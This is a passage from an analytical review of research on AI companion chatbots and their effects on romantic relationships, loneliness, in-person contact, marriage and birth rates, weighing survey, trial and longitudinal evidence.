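| Satisfaction | 49.3% | 56.9% | +7.6 | +36% |
| Stability | 42.4% | 28.2% | −14.2 | −46% |
| Communication | 82.4% | 73.9% | −8.5 | −40% |

For stability, the odds fall from about 0.74 (42.4/57.6) to about 0.39 (28.2/71.8), which matches the reported 46% drop apart from rounding. The likelihood falls by about a third. The difference is greater for communication, where the odds fall by 40% but the likelihood falls by only 10%.

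A 46% cut in the odds of being stable is a smaller change than a 46% cut in the likelihood. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of couples are stable, so the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Cutting the odds by 46% gives 4 × 0.54 = 2.16, which means about 68% of couples are stable (2.16/3.16). Misreading the 46% as a fall in likelihood would put the figure at only 43%.

A 14-point gap in stability is large enough to take seriously. But "stable" here means a high score on three questions, and most people outside the heavy-user group did not score that high either. The researchers also warn in the summary of an "increased likelihood that couples will break up or divorce", but they did not follow anyone to see who broke up.

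### Why were the heavy users more satisfied?

Willoughby and colleagues call the higher satisfaction "fragile". They suggest that people turn to a companion when they are frustrated with their partner, feel better for a while and so never deal with the problem. In their account, the relationship suffers over time, even though the user would say it is going fine.

Chatbots could be soothing people after arguments, but that explanation fits the researchers' own results poorly. When they analysed the satisfaction questions separately, physical intimacy was the only area in which heavy users were more likely to be satisfied. If soothing were the cause, satisfaction with communication should have been higher too. IFS's article about the survey offers the soothing explanation without mentioning that the gain was confined to intimacy. The researchers also suggest that companions provide quick sexual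 satisfaction, which fits better. Yet heavy users reported slightly more sex with their real partners than other people did, so the companions do not seem to have been a substitute for those partners.

A simpler explanation is that some people are more interested in sex and novelty. They might try a sexual chatbot, watch more pornography, and have more sex with their partner and enjoy it, but also be more tempted to leave. This would explain both the satisfaction and the instability even if the chatbot affected neither. The heavy users did watch more pornography, and the researchers did not adjust for that when they compared relationships.

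Some respondents in online panels favour the high end of every scale, which might also contribute to the result. They would report using AI "often" and being "very satisfied", and their relationships would seem unstable if the stability questions asked how often the couple had been in trouble. But this habit is unlikely to be the main reason, because it should have raised satisfaction on every question and the researchers removed people who gave the same answer throughout.

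### Couples, single people and cause

"Secret Soulmates" is a cross-sectional survey that questioned people only once, so it can show that heavy AI use and unstable relationships go together, but not which came first. For example, a woman whose boyfriend has stopped listening to her may start talking to a chatbot because the relationship is already failing. Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge that the direction is unclear, but they do so under a causal heading, "Secret soulmates decrease the stability of real-life relationships".

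Adjusting for age or education does not solve this, because the researchers could not adjust for how well the couple were getting on before the AI use began. The sample also includes only couples who were still together. If AI companions had already broken up some couples, the survey would have missed them and understated the harm. It also could not show whether some couples had stayed together because an AI companion gave one partner an outlet.

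The survey is even weaker evidence about marriage rates. IFS fears that AI companions will keep single people from marrying, but "Secret Soulmates" excluded single people. The higher use among married respondents doesn't refute the fear, since anyone who gave up dating for a chatbot would not have qualified for the survey. To test it, researchers would need to follow single people for several years and compare how many chatbot users and non-users date and marry, adjusting for how much each group wanted to marry at the start. A randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to use a chatbot or not, would provide better evidence of cause, but few trials could last long enough to measure marriage rates.

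## Does independent research show that AI companions displace human relationships?

Researchers outside IFS and the Wheatley Institute have run experiments and followed users for up to a year. Their results suggest that a companion can briefly ease loneliness, but that regular use over several weeks does little to reduce it and may make it worse. Some evidence also suggests that chatbot users see less of other people, though the known effects are small. None of these researchers measured marriages or births.

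### Loneliness

The best evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), in which De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt before and after 15 minutes with a chatbot. In one experiment, they compared a companion with a general assistant that gave no emotional responses and a program that could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. All three ran on GPT-4, so any difference came from how the chatbot responded. According to a 2026 review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the team also had people use a companion daily for a week.

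Longer trials have been less encouraging. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student, texting "Sam" (a chatbot Li's team had designed to be consistently supportive), or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting Sam eased negative moods but reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, according to UBC's *Texting a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The comparison may have slightly favoured the humans. According to the review, the student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier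 conversations, as commercial companions usually do.

In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). By the end, those who had talked to AI were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, although they rated the conversations as pleasant.

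The trial's pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect a change as small as 0.06 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 52nd percentile. The plan also raised the possibility that talking about personal matters every day would make people ruminate. The control group had no daily task, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of dwelling on one's problems. A third group that kept a diary would have helped separate the two.

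The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, which people often cite as evidence that chatbots make users lonely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke and whether the conversations were personal. Their first version reported small advantages for voice after adjusting for time spent chatting, but that adjustment is hard to interpret because voice led people to chat for longer. In a revised version, they found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

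The remaining finding was a correlation. Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more were slightly lonelier and socialised slightly less at the end of the trial, even after adjusting for their starting levels (the coefficients in the first version were 0.03 and −0.05). The researchers did not assign the extra use, so a bad month could have caused both the extra use and the loneliness. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the trial could not show whether using one is better or worse than using none.

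Chatbot use and loneliness may each influence the other. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more emotional isolation, which the survey measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected people felt, but people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more.

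### Why the results differ

De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness immediately after a conversation, whereas the French researchers measured it after a month. Both results could be true of the same person. Someone might feel better after talking to a chatbot in the evening, so they don't call a friend, and they are lonelier by the end of the month. A researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* calls AI companionship a "social snack", which fits this account. The account is still a guess, since none of these studies traced the whole sequence in the same people.

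The studies also compared chatbots with different human alternatives. A stranger in a 15-minute experiment offers only a conversation, which a chatbot can match. A fellow first-year student you text every day for two weeks might introduce you to other people or become a friend.

A third difference is who took part. Most of the people in Fang and colleagues' trial (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot, and the French participants talked to AI because researchers asked them to. These trials are good evidence about what would happen if ordinary adults took up the habit, but weaker evidence about people who sought out a companion, who may get more from it or have worse problems to begin with. Zuckerberg's principle that users know what is valuable to them is about people who have chosen the product.

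### Time with other people

Studies need to measure contact with people separately from loneliness, because a companion could leave someone just as lonely without causing them to lose any friends. The French plan set out two opposite predictions. People might see more of their friends and relatives if AI conversations helped them cope, or less of them if the AI was an easier alternative to company. The results fit the second prediction, since the group assigned to AI ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time in person with friends and family. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances, leaving a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

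A trial of an actual companion app did not find this. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships, though those who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their dealings with other people. Three weeks may be too short for an attachment to form, but the French trial was only a week longer.

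Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran the opposite experiment, assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or, in the control group, one day. Those who stopped for two weeks interacted in person more often than the control group (by 0.18 standard deviations) and were less lonely (by 0.10). The effect on loneliness would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks later, the difference in loneliness remained.

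This is fairly good evidence that AI can reduce human contact, but it is mostly not about companionship. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. If displacement works that way, a ban on AI girlfriends would not prevent most of it. Also, if AI displaces human contact, people who used it more each day should have gained more from giving it up, but they did not. People who had had their accounts longer did gain more, perhaps because AI had become part of their routines.

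The closest evidence on people who chose a companion platform comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent, on average, 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Those who spent less time with people also had lower well-being.

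The researchers describe this as support for displacement, but they asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether it had fallen. Some heavy users may have had little company all along. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not return. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back, and the researchers could only partly correct for that. Even if their model is right, the loss of well-being from reduced human contact is only about 0.02 standard deviations.

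Zuckerberg's prediction that AI would probably not replace in-person connection is therefore still plausible if "replace" means that people give up their friends. Two randomised trials support a smaller claim, that regular use leads some people to spend slightly less time with others, although neither tested an app built for companionship.

### People with no company to lose

Those are average effects, and the strongest argument for AI companions concerns unusually isolated people. The psychologist Paul Bloom makes it in a *New Yorker* essay, *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025). He describes widows and widowers who have outlived their friends, and people cut off by blindness, immobility or dementia. Chronic loneliness is painful and bad for health, and there is not enough money or labour to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener. For people this isolated,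 a chatbot displaces nobody, and Bloom thinks that refusing even to explore this kind of comfort can begin to seem cruel.

Bloom quotes the cognitive scientist Molly Crockett, who objects that frightened people want "socially embedded care", meaning care from someone who is part of their life. Bloom agrees that people often need a person but replies that not everyone has one available. His reply seems right but incomplete.

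It is less certain that the chatbot helps such people. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness, but a pilot is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The trials mostly tested other people. Li's students had just arrived at a university full of potential friends, and the French sample was of adults in general. To test Bloom's claim, researchers would have to recruit isolated people and compare a chatbot with whatever help they would otherwise get, which is often nothing.

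In Li's trial, the students who texted a human did better, but the researchers had found that human for them. Freeland Fisher points out in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that ordinary life rarely includes anyone whose job is to pair people up. The trial gives universities a good reason to introduce students to each other, but it doesn't show that a lonely person who deletes a companion app will find a friend.

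Isolated people may also be the most vulnerable to AI companions, which would complicate Bloom's argument. Stanford HAI describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few ties are drawn into intense use, see even less of others and become lonelier. The evidence is correlational, but it is a reason to make "no company to lose" a fairly strict test. A housebound woman of 90 would usually pass it, but a man of 25 with little company because he has just moved to a new city could still lose the friends he would otherwise make.

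Bloom worries about that second group too. He draws on the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, who saw loneliness as a biological signal like hunger. It pushes people to text a friend or turn up to brunch, and to ask what they might be doing that drives others away. A companion that eases loneliness could remove the reason to do any of this, and one that always agrees gives users no sign that they need to change. Bloom imagines an adult who "loses the knack for apologizing" because a digital friend never pushes back. IFS's writers made this argument only for children, and Bloom extends it to adults.

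However, this worry assumes that companions relieve loneliness. If a month of AI conversations leaves people lonelier, as in the French trial, the signal remains and may even be stronger. Bloom's argument then applies mainly to the short-term relief that De Freitas and colleagues found, which might be just enough to keep someone at home for the evening. De Freitas writes in To Vima that the best apps work well against loneliness, but that it isn't yet known whether they will isolate people from real relationships.

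Companions might also directly help people with human contact. De Freitas mentions that they can play a partner so that a user can practise a difficult conversation, much as Zuckerberg said people were doing with Meta AI. The 2026 review describes some evidence that habits from talking to companions carry over to human relationships, and the reports of greater social impact from participants in Guingrich and Graziano's trial are at least consistent with that. But a person's own report that a chatbot affected their relationships is weak evidence that it improved them. The French trial counted meetings and meals, and the average effect was negative. Those participants were discussing their feelings and concerns, though, not rehearsing what to say to somebody, and a trial of rehearsal could turn out differently.

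### Marriage and births

There is much less evidence on family formation. The longest of these studies lasted only about a year. The French researchers planned to ask about satisfaction with a partner, but they did not track whether single people found one.

In Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users, single people made up 41% of the original sample and 52% of those who returned for the second survey. People who were single at the start were more likely to return, so the increase is not good evidence of breakups. Being single did not significantly predict more use of the chatbot for companionship a year later, after controlling for earlier use. This counts slightly against the idea that AI companions mainly replace a missing partner, although under 4% of these users described their chatbot as romantic.

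AI companions cannot explain the decline in US marriage and fertility rates through 2019, but they could still add to it. In official statistics, the marriage rate fell from about 8 per 1,000 people in 2000 to about 6 in 2019, and the fertility rate fell from about 2.1 children per woman in 2007 to about 1.7 in 2019. Replika had existed for only two years by then, and ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. The marriage rate was again about 6 per 1,000 in 2023, so there was no sudden drop as chatbots spread. However, few people were using companions heavily at that point, so any effect on them would barely change the national rate.

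Chatbots could make people talk less without anyone intending it, as smartphones, the usual analogy, may have done. The number of words people speak in a day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, and Osmonbekov lists technology among the major reasons for the decline. The figure alone does not establish that phones were responsible, because the period begins two years before the first iPhone and much else changed during it.

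The analogy could also understate the danger. People often use a phone to reach another person, and they may arrange to meet. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an AI companion can take up someone's social attention without involving another person, so friends and relatives lose company too. But almost everyone has a phone and many people spend hours a day on it, whereas participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged about five minutes a day with the chatbot. The effect on marriage would depend largely on what people stop doing to make time for a companion. A single man is less likely to meet someone if he talks to a companion instead of going out, but not if he talks to it instead of watching videos alone.
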